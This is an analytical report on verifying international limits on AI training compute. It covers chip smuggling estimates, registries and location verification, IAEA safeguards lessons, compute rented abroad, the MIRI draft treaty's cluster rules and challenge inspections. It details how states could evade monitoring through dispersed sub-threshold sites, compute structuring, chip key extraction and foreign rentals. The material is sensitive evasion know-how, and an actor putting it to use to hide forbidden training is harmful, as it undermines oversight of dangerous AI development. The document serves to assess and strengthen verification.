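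The Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed is a small example of the balance. It had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, according to press reports that Epoch AI cites, but Nvidia found equipment equivalent to only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The remaining 50,000 chips, or about 111,000 H100-equivalents, do not prove smuggling, and Epoch AI allows that none of them may have gone to China. But investigators could use the comparison to identify which company to examine before they had located any missing chip. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, also examined Megaspeed and warns that its findings almost certainly understate the volume of diverted chips, because it searched only six months of government records and counted only chips that the documents named.

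Comparing two countries' trade records can expose missing shipments in the same way. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers the difference consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. That would be about 100,000 chips at the price per chip in the largest American smuggling indictment. Customs offices may also date or classify the same shipment differently, so a mismatch justifies an investigation but does not prove smuggling.

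A low-capability state would need 544 chips for the 34-site network, less than 0.1 per cent of Epoch AI's central estimate of the number China has smuggled. One dealer in China told reporters that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another described a single order of 2,000. In a similar market, two or three ordinary purchases would supply the network. If investigators discovered a quarter of all smuggled shipments, one shipment of 544 chips would have a three-in-four chance of escaping detection.

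Spot checks by the seller may not prevent this. One $120 million order was large enough to trigger a mandatory inspection by Nvidia, yet Epoch AI still lists its 2,400 chips among those allegedly smuggled. Chips can be moved again after an inspection, so a reliable count requires tracking them after the sale.

### Registries and signals that locate a chip

A chip registry would list every chip's serial number, model, owner and location, and owners would have to report each transfer. Governments already collect some of this information. In March 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that the United States had asked Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips entering the country, so that servers would not "suddenly move to another ship." Malaysia's trade minister set up a task force to tighten the rules. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that export controls alone do not let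 governments verify who uses a chip after it is sold or detect whether it has been diverted through a third country.

Location verification would test the registry's entries remotely. The satellite navigation system GPS is unsuitable because an owner can fake its signals, which in any case often fail to penetrate data centre walls. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, considers signal delay the most promising alternative. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* describes how it would work:

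1. The operators set up "landmark" servers at known places around the world.
2. A landmark sends a message to a chip, which replies at once. The chip proves its identity with a secret cryptographic key stored inside it.
3. The landmark measures the time until the reply arrives. Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so a reply after 5 milliseconds has covered at most 1,000 kilometres in both directions, and the chip is no more than 500 kilometres away.

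An owner can delay the reply, which makes the chip seem further away, but cannot make the signal travel faster than light. The measurement therefore gives a maximum distance. This helps verify absence mainly by ruling out chips that are in other countries. If a chip's reply reaches a landmark in Texas within 5 milliseconds, the chip cannot be in Central Asia, and the verifier can remove it from the list of chips that might be hidden there.

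Chips that do not respond remain on the list. A chip may fail to respond because its owner has hidden it, or because it is broken, switched off or disconnected. If one in a thousand of 10 million registered chips failed to respond for innocent reasons, the verifier would have 10,000 unexplained cases, eighteen times the number of chips in the 34-site network. Investigators would have to follow these up through the registered owners.

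The secret key is another weak point. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel warn that someone with physical access to a chip might extract its key, which would let another machine answer in the chip's place. They propose identifying each chip by small differences in its hardware instead. Their prototype recognised chips with up to 100 per cent accuracy, but only in small-scale tests.

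In the United States, the proposed Chip Security Act would require companies to verify that advanced chips stay in authorised locations. The bill would not require a mechanism for disabling chips remotely, according to *The Chip Security Act* by CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill. More ambitious functions, such as counting a chip's operations in tamper-resistant hardware, would take longer. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate of 18 months to 4 years to develop such functions and another 4 years before enough chips had them.

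A system that depends on new hardware would not cover older chips, but their share of total computing power is falling fast. The computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. If the total stock grew at the same rate, the chips in use at the end of 2025 would make up about 6 per cent of it three years later. They would still amount to about 20 million H100-equivalents, minus any that had worn out. Old chips can still train models. One of Rahman's networks, for example, consists entirely of A100s, which Nvidia introduced in 2020.

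*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes a census of these older chips, based on the makers' records and any government registries. The census could reach high coverage fairly easily, because a few multinational companies hold most of the chips in large data centres and already keep records for export controls. According to the paper, it probably could not be complete or prove that no secret government data centre exists, since governments may press companies to falsify their records, but it should reduce the unaccounted computing power to a level comparable with other marginal sources, such as consumer chips. That may still be too much if the cap is one that 544 chips can break.

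### What nuclear inspectors learned from Iraq

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has kept similar accounts for decades. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty obliges states without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear material. Under the standard agreement from the early 1970s, known as INFCIRC/153, each state declares its material and facilities. Inspectors then compare the amount they measure with the amount that should be present according to records of what entered and left. The difference, called "material unaccounted for", corresponds to U in the chip balance. The IAEA sets its inspection goals by a "significant quantity", which is roughly the amount a state would need for one bomb. For plutonium, it is 8 kilograms.

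Accounts of declared material did not reveal Iraq's large secret programme to enrich uranium for weapons, because the programme relied largely on material and equipment that Iraq had never declared. Iraq had joined the treaty, and inspectors regularly visited its declared facilities at the Tuwaitha research centre. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors with new powers from the UN Security Council uncovered the programme, part of it in other buildings at Tuwaitha.

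In response, the IAEA's governing board approved the Model Additional Protocol in 1997. States that adopt it must also declare uranium mines, research on the nuclear fuel cycle, and the manufacture and export of certain equipment. Inspectors can visit more places at short notice and take environmental samples. Traces of uranium or plutonium in these samples may reveal undeclared work.

The IAEA also began to draw conclusions about each state as a whole, combining inspection results with satellite images, trade data and other information. For a state with only the older agreement, it normally concludes that declared material has remained in peaceful use. If the protocol is in force and the evidence is sufficient, it can conclude that all nuclear material has remained in peaceful use. This second conclusion is the nuclear equivalent of absence verification. An AI verifier who checked only declared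 chips would be in the same position as the IAEA before 1991.

Chips are easier to account for than nuclear material in some ways. Inspectors can count them exactly, whereas measurements at a plant that processes uranium or plutonium in bulk always have some error. Many countries can mine uranium, but very few can make advanced AI chips. Chips also lose much of their value within several years, while plutonium remains usable in weapons for far longer.

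In other respects, nuclear inspectors have the easier job. They can detect nuclear material from particles in dust samples, but chips leave no such trace. Physics keeps the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb fairly stable, whereas better training methods keep reducing the number of chips needed for a dangerous model. Chips are also ordinary commercial goods, and companies had sold millions of them before anyone proposed a registry. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* draws on the IAEA's example to argue that monitoring equipment need not be tamper-proof as long as inspectors can see that someone has tampered with it. Such equipment helps only with chips that inspectors have already found.

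The comparison between chips and plutonium fails most clearly when a state uses chips it does not possess. A state must obtain the plutonium for a bomb, but it can train a model on chips rented in another country and bring home only the finished weights.

### Computing power rented abroad

The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with hard drives full of training data, planning to build AI models on Nvidia chips in Malaysian data centres and take the results back to China (Fortune, June 2025). Malaysia's government said it was verifying such reports. A count of the chips in China would miss this computing power, and monitoring China's internet traffic would not have shown the transfer because the data travelled by air.

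American export controls generally allow Chinese customers to rent chips abroad, subject to restrictions on use and checks against sanctions lists. Epoch AI leaves this rented computing power out of its figures for China. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the American government cannot know how China uses computing power unless cloud companies have to identify their customers.

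A low-capability state that rented chips would have no reason to spread its training across sites. About 1,460 H100s in one foreign data centre could perform 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, using 8-bit arithmetic at 40 per cent of their rated speed. These chips would leave no remainder in the state's own balance and would appear as declared holdings in the host country's, so the verifier would have to detect the violation by monitoring what the chips do.

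To make that harder, the customer could use compute structuring and divide the work among several accounts or cloud companies. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, distinguish three forms:

- In sequential structuring, one account trains the model for a while and passes the partly trained weights to the next. Each stage stays below the reporting threshold.
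- In disaggregated structuring, several accounts train replicas at the same time and exchange updates, as in low-communication training.
- In masking, the customer disguises training as another kind of work, such as running a finished model or a weather simulation.

Seferis and Fist expect the sequential form to be the simplest and cheapest, because the training hardly changes. Ten accounts could each perform 10^24 FLOP in turn and together reach 10^25. The weights would move only nine times, so even a slow connection would be enough. The customer would also avoid the loss of quality that comes with many replicas.

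They conclude that providers could probably detect all three forms. Cloud companies already know how many chips a customer has reserved and for how long, and they measure network traffic and energy use for their own purposes. If they verified customers' identities and reported large jobs to a central body, that body could add up the work done under different accounts without seeing the customers' code or data. It could use coded identifiers instead of names.

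This depends on several assumptions that may not hold for a state. Seferis and Fist assume that fewer than ten providers can run frontier training, but a run of 10^25 FLOP needs much less capacity, and Epoch AI counts dozens of smaller AI cloud companies. Seferis and Fist also assume that developers want to finish within about 18 months, and they regard a delay of three years or more as effectively safe. Rahman's hidden developer takes 740 days, which is between the two. A government could also rent computing capacity through front companies in several countries, so checking a customer's identity would help only if the provider found out who was behind the company.

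Recognising training from the outside is also uncertain. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a classifier that identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy from signals such as power and network use. That result came from cooperative conditions, and nobody has systematically tested such classifiers against customers who disguise their work. Accuracy also falls when a run is spread across providers. Seferis and Fist think the main obstacle is political, because companies in the United States, Europe and China would have to report to a common body. A provider in a country outside the agreement would not have to report.

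## How proposed agreements deal with dispersed training

Chip makers, importers and cloud companies will report to a common body only if an agreement obliges them to. Several groups have drafted such agreements or designed ways to verify them. No government has adopted any of these, so they show what rules could require but not how well they would work. The most detailed is MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Its drafters concede that the political will for it does not yet exist. Under the draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would stop AI development from advancing towards superintelligence. An Executive Council, initially just those two countries, would make the main decisions. A technical body would keep the registers and coordinate monitoring.

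### Limits on runs and limits on clusters

The draft bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP and further training of existing models above 10^23 FLOP. A run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP may go ahead if the developer submits its code and data beforehand and if American and Chinese inspectors at the site approve it in writing. Low-precision operations, such as 8-bit arithmetic, count in full toward these limits.

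Because outsiders cannot observe a run's total compute, the draft also regulates clusters. Any set of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s must be in a declared and monitored facility. Chips belong to the same set if they meet any of these conditions:

- They are in the same place.
- The links between their servers carry more than 25 Gbps in total.
- They are networked to work on the same task.

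The drafters chose the number 16 partly by calculating how long a forbidden training run would take on unmonitored chips. At half their rated 8-bit speed, 16 H100s need 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24, which the drafters consider impractical. This reasoning assumes that each site works alone, but 34 such sites training one model together would pass 10^24 FLOP in about three weeks.

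The threshold also gives little protection against further training of published models. At the same speed, 16 H100s would reach the limit of 10^23 FLOP in 73 days, so a state could break this limit at a single site that it never had to register. The drafters estimate that developers had trained 50 to 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and they expect the weights of many such models to be public.

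According to MIRI, the drafters chose a limit of 25 Gbps because it is slower than the links inside AI clusters but faster than almost any internet connection outside a data centre. Developers considered ordinary connections too slow for training. But in Rahman's simulation, each site needs less than 40 Mbps, about 1/600 of the limit. A dispersed run would still be illegal because its chips work on the same task, but inspectors who found one site might be unable to prove the violation.

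### The gap and the memory limit

Rahman, who studied dispersed training in 2026, found a gap in cluster rules, which measured only computing speed. An American executive order in force from October 2023 to January 2025 had the same gap. It required owners to report clusters with fast internal links that could perform more than 10^20 operations per second.

Some older chips have a lot of memory for their speed. Fifty A100s are about as fast as 16 H100s but have 4,000 gigabytes of memory instead of 1,280. By Rahman's estimate, an unregistered site could train a model of about 240 billion parameters on the A100s, compared with about 91 billion on the H100s. The extra memory helps an evader because a dispersed network otherwise has to spend much of its compute overtraining a small model.

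MIRI therefore amended the definition so that a set of chips also needs registration if it has more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the amount on 16 H100s. Rahman estimates that an evader would need about five times as many sites to produce a model of the same quality, and that a 10^25 FLOP run would cost roughly 50 per cent more. MIRI's earlier summary also gives five times as many sites, but a near doubling of cost for "frontier-scale models". Neither source shows the calculation. Costs can rise much less than the number of sites because each site is smaller. If a site of A100s shrinks from 50 chips to 16, five times as many sites hold only 1.6 times as many chips.

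The table applies the amended rule to the networks in Rahman's simulation.

| Simulated network | Chips at each site | Memory at each site | Must register under the amended rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 sites | 16 H100s | 1,280 GB | no |
| 7, 34 and 101 sites | 16 GH200s | 2,304 GB | yes |
| 625 sites | 50 A100s | 4,000 GB | yes |
| 2,880 and 4,706 sites | 16 H100s | 1,280 GB | no |

The amendment covers only the middle of the range. The two-site network can still exceed the draft's main cap with $1.6 million of hardware, because each site is exactly at the speed and memory limits, not over them.

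Even for a 10^25 FLOP run, the claimed increase in cost applies mainly to evaders with ordinary internet connections. At 100 Mbps, the cheapest network uses GH200s, which the amendment covers, but at 300 Mbps or more it uses sites of 16 H100s, which the amendment does not cover. A government with 1 Gbps lines could still build the 16-site, $12.9 million network, whose quality-adjusted compute is only about a tenth lower than that of the 34-site network.

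Rahman acknowledges that evasion would still be possible under the memory limit, which is meant to make an evader buy more equipment and employ more people at more sites, giving investigators more to find. Rahman also expects the limit to cause ordinary users little inconvenience, since a standard server with eight H100s has only 640 gigabytes of memory. But a newer server with eight B200s has roughly 1.5 terabytes, so a university that bought one would have to register it.

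### Moving chips into monitored facilities

The registration rules matter most if many chips remain unmonitored, which the draft is meant to prevent. Within 120 days, every party must find all its covered clusters and place them in declared facilities. It must also submit a register of their locations, types, quantities and, where available, serial numbers, and update it at least every 90 days. Owners keep their chips and may use them remotely.

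Some clauses bar parties from breaking up a cluster to escape the definition, rotating chips among sites to defeat monitoring, or keeping chips in so many places that monitoring becomes infeasible. The technical body can order a party to consolidate its chips further. Read literally, this power covers all AI chips, so the body could respond to suspicious small, scattered sites without proving that they were used together to train a model. But another clause lets owners keep smaller sets of chips outside declared facilities, so a state could dispute such an order.

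The 120-day deadline also conflicts with the draft's timetable. Under an appendix, authorities would be monitoring clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. Finding the clusters between 16 and 100 would take until the second year. By the drafters' figures, 50 H100s could reach 10^24 FLOP in about 234 days, so a cluster of that size could complete a forbidden run on its own before anyone registered it.

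The appendix also rates methods by the size of cluster they can help other countries find. The ratings are the drafters' judgments, not measured success rates.

| Method | 10,000 H100-equivalents | 1,000 | 100 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite and aerial images | very useful | somewhat useful | – | – |
| Power monitoring | very useful | – | – | – |
| Inspections | very useful | very useful | very useful | somewhat useful |
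| Interviews and human intelligence | somewhat useful | somewhat useful | somewhat useful | somewhat useful |
| Supply chain tracking | very useful | very useful | very useful | very useful |
| Black market monitoring | very useful | very useful | very useful | very useful |
| Whistleblower programmes | very useful | very useful | very useful | very useful |

The methods that look for buildings stop working as clusters shrink, while those that follow chips or depend on informants keep their ratings. If the ratings are right, a verifier concerned about sites of 16 H100s already has to rely on tracking chips through the supply chain and on informants. The rating for whistleblower programmes is doubtful, though, because the drafters consider them very useful for international verification at every cluster size, whereas Rahman rates their effectiveness against states as low.

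The draft would also restrict research. Parties would have to control or prohibit work on distributed training methods that could allow superintelligence to be developed outside monitored facilities, and could not fund, teach or publish prohibited research. This could slow the improvements that make dispersal less wasteful, but DiLoCo and its successors are already public. The drafters' main reason for restricting research is that the compute needed for a given capability falls about threefold a year. If that continued, the size of the clusters that need monitoring would fall at the same rate, and consumer computers would eventually be enough to reach that capability.

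### Challenge inspections

Suspicion of a particular building could lead to a challenge inspection, a visit at short notice. Under the MIRI draft, whose procedure follows the Chemical Weapons Convention, it would work as follows:

1. A party requests an inspection, or the technical body's analysts identify a site, on the basis of credible information.
2. The Executive Council decides by consensus, so either the United States or China can block the visit.
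3. The host state must give access within 24 hours. Until then, officials from a party may watch the site and inspect people and vehicles leaving it.
4. A team approved by both the host and the party that requested the visit enters the site. It reports only what is relevant to the agreement.

This procedure suits a large data centre, which nobody could empty in a day. But sixteen H100s fit in two servers, so at a small site the result depends on how quickly officials begin watching the exits.

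The draft allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country, unless the council changes the limit. This would rule out the coordinated visits that Rahman recommends for networks of more than 20 sites. Inspectors could visit at most 20 sites of a 34-site network in the first year. Visiting 101 sites would take more than five years, and visiting 4,706 would take about 235. Even if records at one site revealed the others, the operators would have time to close the other sites unless the council quickly agreed to raise the limit.

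Someone must also supply the credible information. MIRI's summary says that council members could carry out random inspections, but the draft's procedure applies only to suspected sites. The need for consensus is another obstacle, because a state allied with one of the two council members might count on that member's veto.

To encourage informants, the draft would require parties to offer them and their families asylum, travel documents and protection from retaliation. It does not require the financial rewards that Rahman favours. The drafters regard payment as an option but note that some people may see it as paying citizens to betray their country.

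### Layers of verification and the part that fails first

Baker and colleagues take a different approach. They do not propose particular caps, but describe six largely independent layers of verification, any of which could in principle verify compliance on its own if fully developed:

- security features built into AI chips
- devices that intercept data passing between chips
- sensors that measure signs such as power use
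- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with personnel
- national intelligence work

Satellite images are not one of the layers. Baker and colleagues list them among the less robust methods that could support the six.

The technical layers are of little direct use against hidden sites, because inspectors can attach a sensor or data tap only to chips they have found. Baker and colleagues also expect that states could circumvent these layers until researchers solve a long list of problems. States could introduce the three personnel-based layers sooner, but it is uncertain how well they would work. Whistleblowing depends on how many people take part in a violation and how loyal they are, and interviews depend on how well those people lie. Other countries may find it hard to check what an intelligence agency reports.

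Those three layers may also be less independent than they appear, because all of them rely to some extent on people who know about the project. A state that told very few people would weaken all three at once. The design is meant for violations that use thousands of chips for several months. It also aims to rule out large, decentralised collections of chips, but a network of 544 chips is below that scale.

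In *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), Harack and colleagues proposed a design similar to Baker and colleagues'. According to Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison, both designs include inspectors, cameras, monitoring on and around the chips, a registry of chip locations, satellite images and whistleblower protections. Harack and colleagues would also inspect chip factories and monitor electricity use, which could help uncover undeclared chips or sites. Baker and colleagues would also use signals intelligence and rerun declared work to check that the owner described it correctly.

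Koopmanschap and Barten start from the principle that any computing capacity large enough to violate an agreement must be under control. They divide the task into three parts:

- Preventing escape means making sure that monitored facilities do no forbidden work.
- Preventing uncontrolled acquisition means making sure that new chips go into monitored facilities.
- Detecting hidden capacity means finding existing chips outside those facilities.

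They sort the measures in eight proposals into these parts. The table gives the number of categories of measure in six of the proposals, including the treaty proposals by Al Ramiah and colleagues, Miotti and colleagues, and Aguirre. The counts show what each proposal covers, not how well its measures would work.

| Proposal | Cap on training compute | Preventing escape (of 15) | Preventing acquisition (of 11) | Detecting hidden capacity (of 8) |
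|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | 10^24 FLOP | 11 | 9 | 6 |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Harack and colleagues | open | 9 | 3 | 5 |
| Baker and colleagues | open | 7 | 3 | 5 |

Two of the four proposals with a cap include no measure for finding hidden chips. Of the eight proposals, only the MIRI draft requires parties to consolidate their chips into monitored facilities.

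Koopmanschap and Barten argue that as the compute needed for a violation falls, detecting hidden capacity becomes infeasible before the other two parts of verification, monitoring known facilities and tracking new chips. Those two have a last resort that works however little compute a violation needs, but verifiers have none for a site they don't know about. If inspectors can't tell what a monitored facility is doing, they can have its power cut. If they can't track new chips, governments can halt production, because only a few factories in the world can make them.

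Dispersed training strengthens this argument. Koopmanschap and Barten count detection as successful when no facility above the threshold remains unknown. Detection could succeed by that standard while a network of sites, each below the threshold, trains a forbidden model. Their general principle covers combinations of chips, but they estimate where detection fails only for single facilities. They mention low-bandwidth training as a trend that makes a threshold harder to enforce, but they don't estimate its effect.

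Because progress on the other two parts may be easier, they do not conclude that researchers should concentrate on detection. They leave out legal and commercial obstacles and do not examine how rival states would check each other's enforcement.

### Whether verification has to change

Searching for large sites is most useful under a high cap on training compute, and against states that could not obtain enough chips for several medium-sized sites. One view is that such searches are still enough to detect the most advanced training. The largest clusters are hard to hide, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes an assessment that it is "unclear to what extent low-communication training can keep up with the frontier". Rahman's simulation supports this view for very small sites, which cannot hold a frontier-sized model. But fifteen sites of 10 megawatts, each near the limit of satellite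 detection, could together match a 2025 frontier run, and a cap of 10^24 FLOP is about 500 times lower than such a run.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports Mueller's objection that governing AI would require control of all distributed computing. The best reply is that large training runs still use specialised chips, which few companies can make, so an agreement can track those chips without monitoring every computer. This reply would weaken if better training methods made consumer hardware sufficient, which is why the MIRI drafters want to restrict research as well as chips.

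Limits on data links are a less convincing answer to Mueller. The same paper reports a warning from Al Ramiah and colleagues that such limits are "increasingly questionable" because large-scale training can now use a hundredth of the usual bandwidth, though their own proposal includes bandwidth restrictions. Rahman expects that chips that communicate at high bandwidth only within authorised groups would block DiLoCo. This is hard to reconcile with the finding that each site needs less than 40 Mbps, unless the chips also blocked slow connections.

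Rahman concludes that governments can monitor dispersed training if they combine chip registries with whistleblower programmes, challenge inspections and ordinary intelligence work. However, Rahman rates whistleblower programmes as having low effectiveness against states, and challenge inspections, the memory limit and a chip registry with location verification as having only medium effectiveness. Rahman accepts that no single measure would defeat a determined state.

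Several moderately effective measures could be strong in combination if they failed for different reasons, but some would fail together. A state that used unregistered chips would avoid both the registry and location checks, and inspectors would have no address to visit. Many existing chips lack the firmware for location checks, and an evader could use them alongside newer, tracked chips.

Rahman's conclusion is more convincing for low-capability states than for large powers. A low-capability state has few legitimate chips among which to hide illicit ones, and dispersing its training would require it to obtain more. This advantage for verifiers depends on a reliable initial chip count and effective action against smuggling. Rented chips are a separate problem. The MIRI draft would have chips in member countries monitored even when foreign customers used them, but it would not cover a cloud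 company in a country that had refused to join.

### What a low-capability state would have to accept

Verification by site searches would require even a country with no AI chips to tolerate satellite surveillance and possibly overflights, hand over electricity records, and admit inspectors to its buildings, including factories with high power use. The MIRI draft's appendix suggests, for example, sending inspectors to all aluminium smelters to confirm that nobody has converted them into data centres. After a challenge, officials could search vehicles leaving a military base or a private company.

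Lowering an agreement's limits increases the burden of inspection, because smaller sites resemble more ordinary buildings. If a search wrongly flagged 500 buildings, checking them at 20 a year would take 25 years, and a compliant state could be under suspicion for much of that time.

The work of accounting for imports depends mainly on how many chips a country has. The MIRI draft would require 14 days' notice and the technical body's approval before any planned transfer of AI chips, even within the country. Broken chips would count as working until officials certified their destruction. A government would also have to show foreigners purchases it might prefer to keep secret, including military ones. A country with 5,000 chips in 625 servers could manage this work, and foreign manufacturers and sellers would do much of the record-keeping.

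Consolidation could be harder on small countries than on large ones. The draft would let most existing data centres with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents stay where they are, with monitoring added, but would move clusters of fewer than 1,000 into secured facilities. In a low-capability state, every covered cluster could be small enough to be moved. Universities and hospitals there would then have to use their own machines remotely, while large American companies kept theirs on site.

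Import accounts miss unrecorded chips, so some inspections would still be necessary, but the accounts could help parties decide when to request them. An unexplained gap of several hundred chips is a more specific reason for a visit than an unusual cooling unit. Inspectors would not know from the gap which building to enter, so they would probably begin with the importer and the last recorded owner.

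In return, members could buy AI chips with a presumption of approval, while sales to countries outside the agreement would normally be refused. The Executive Council's members would fund the regular budget, so a low-capability state outside the council would neither pay into it nor vote on the rules. The council could amend the agreement by consensus, and the head of the technical body could change the compute and cluster thresholds immediately for up to 30 days in response to a security risk. A state that objected could withdraw with 12 months' notice, but it would have to give up its covered clusters or make them permanently unusable.
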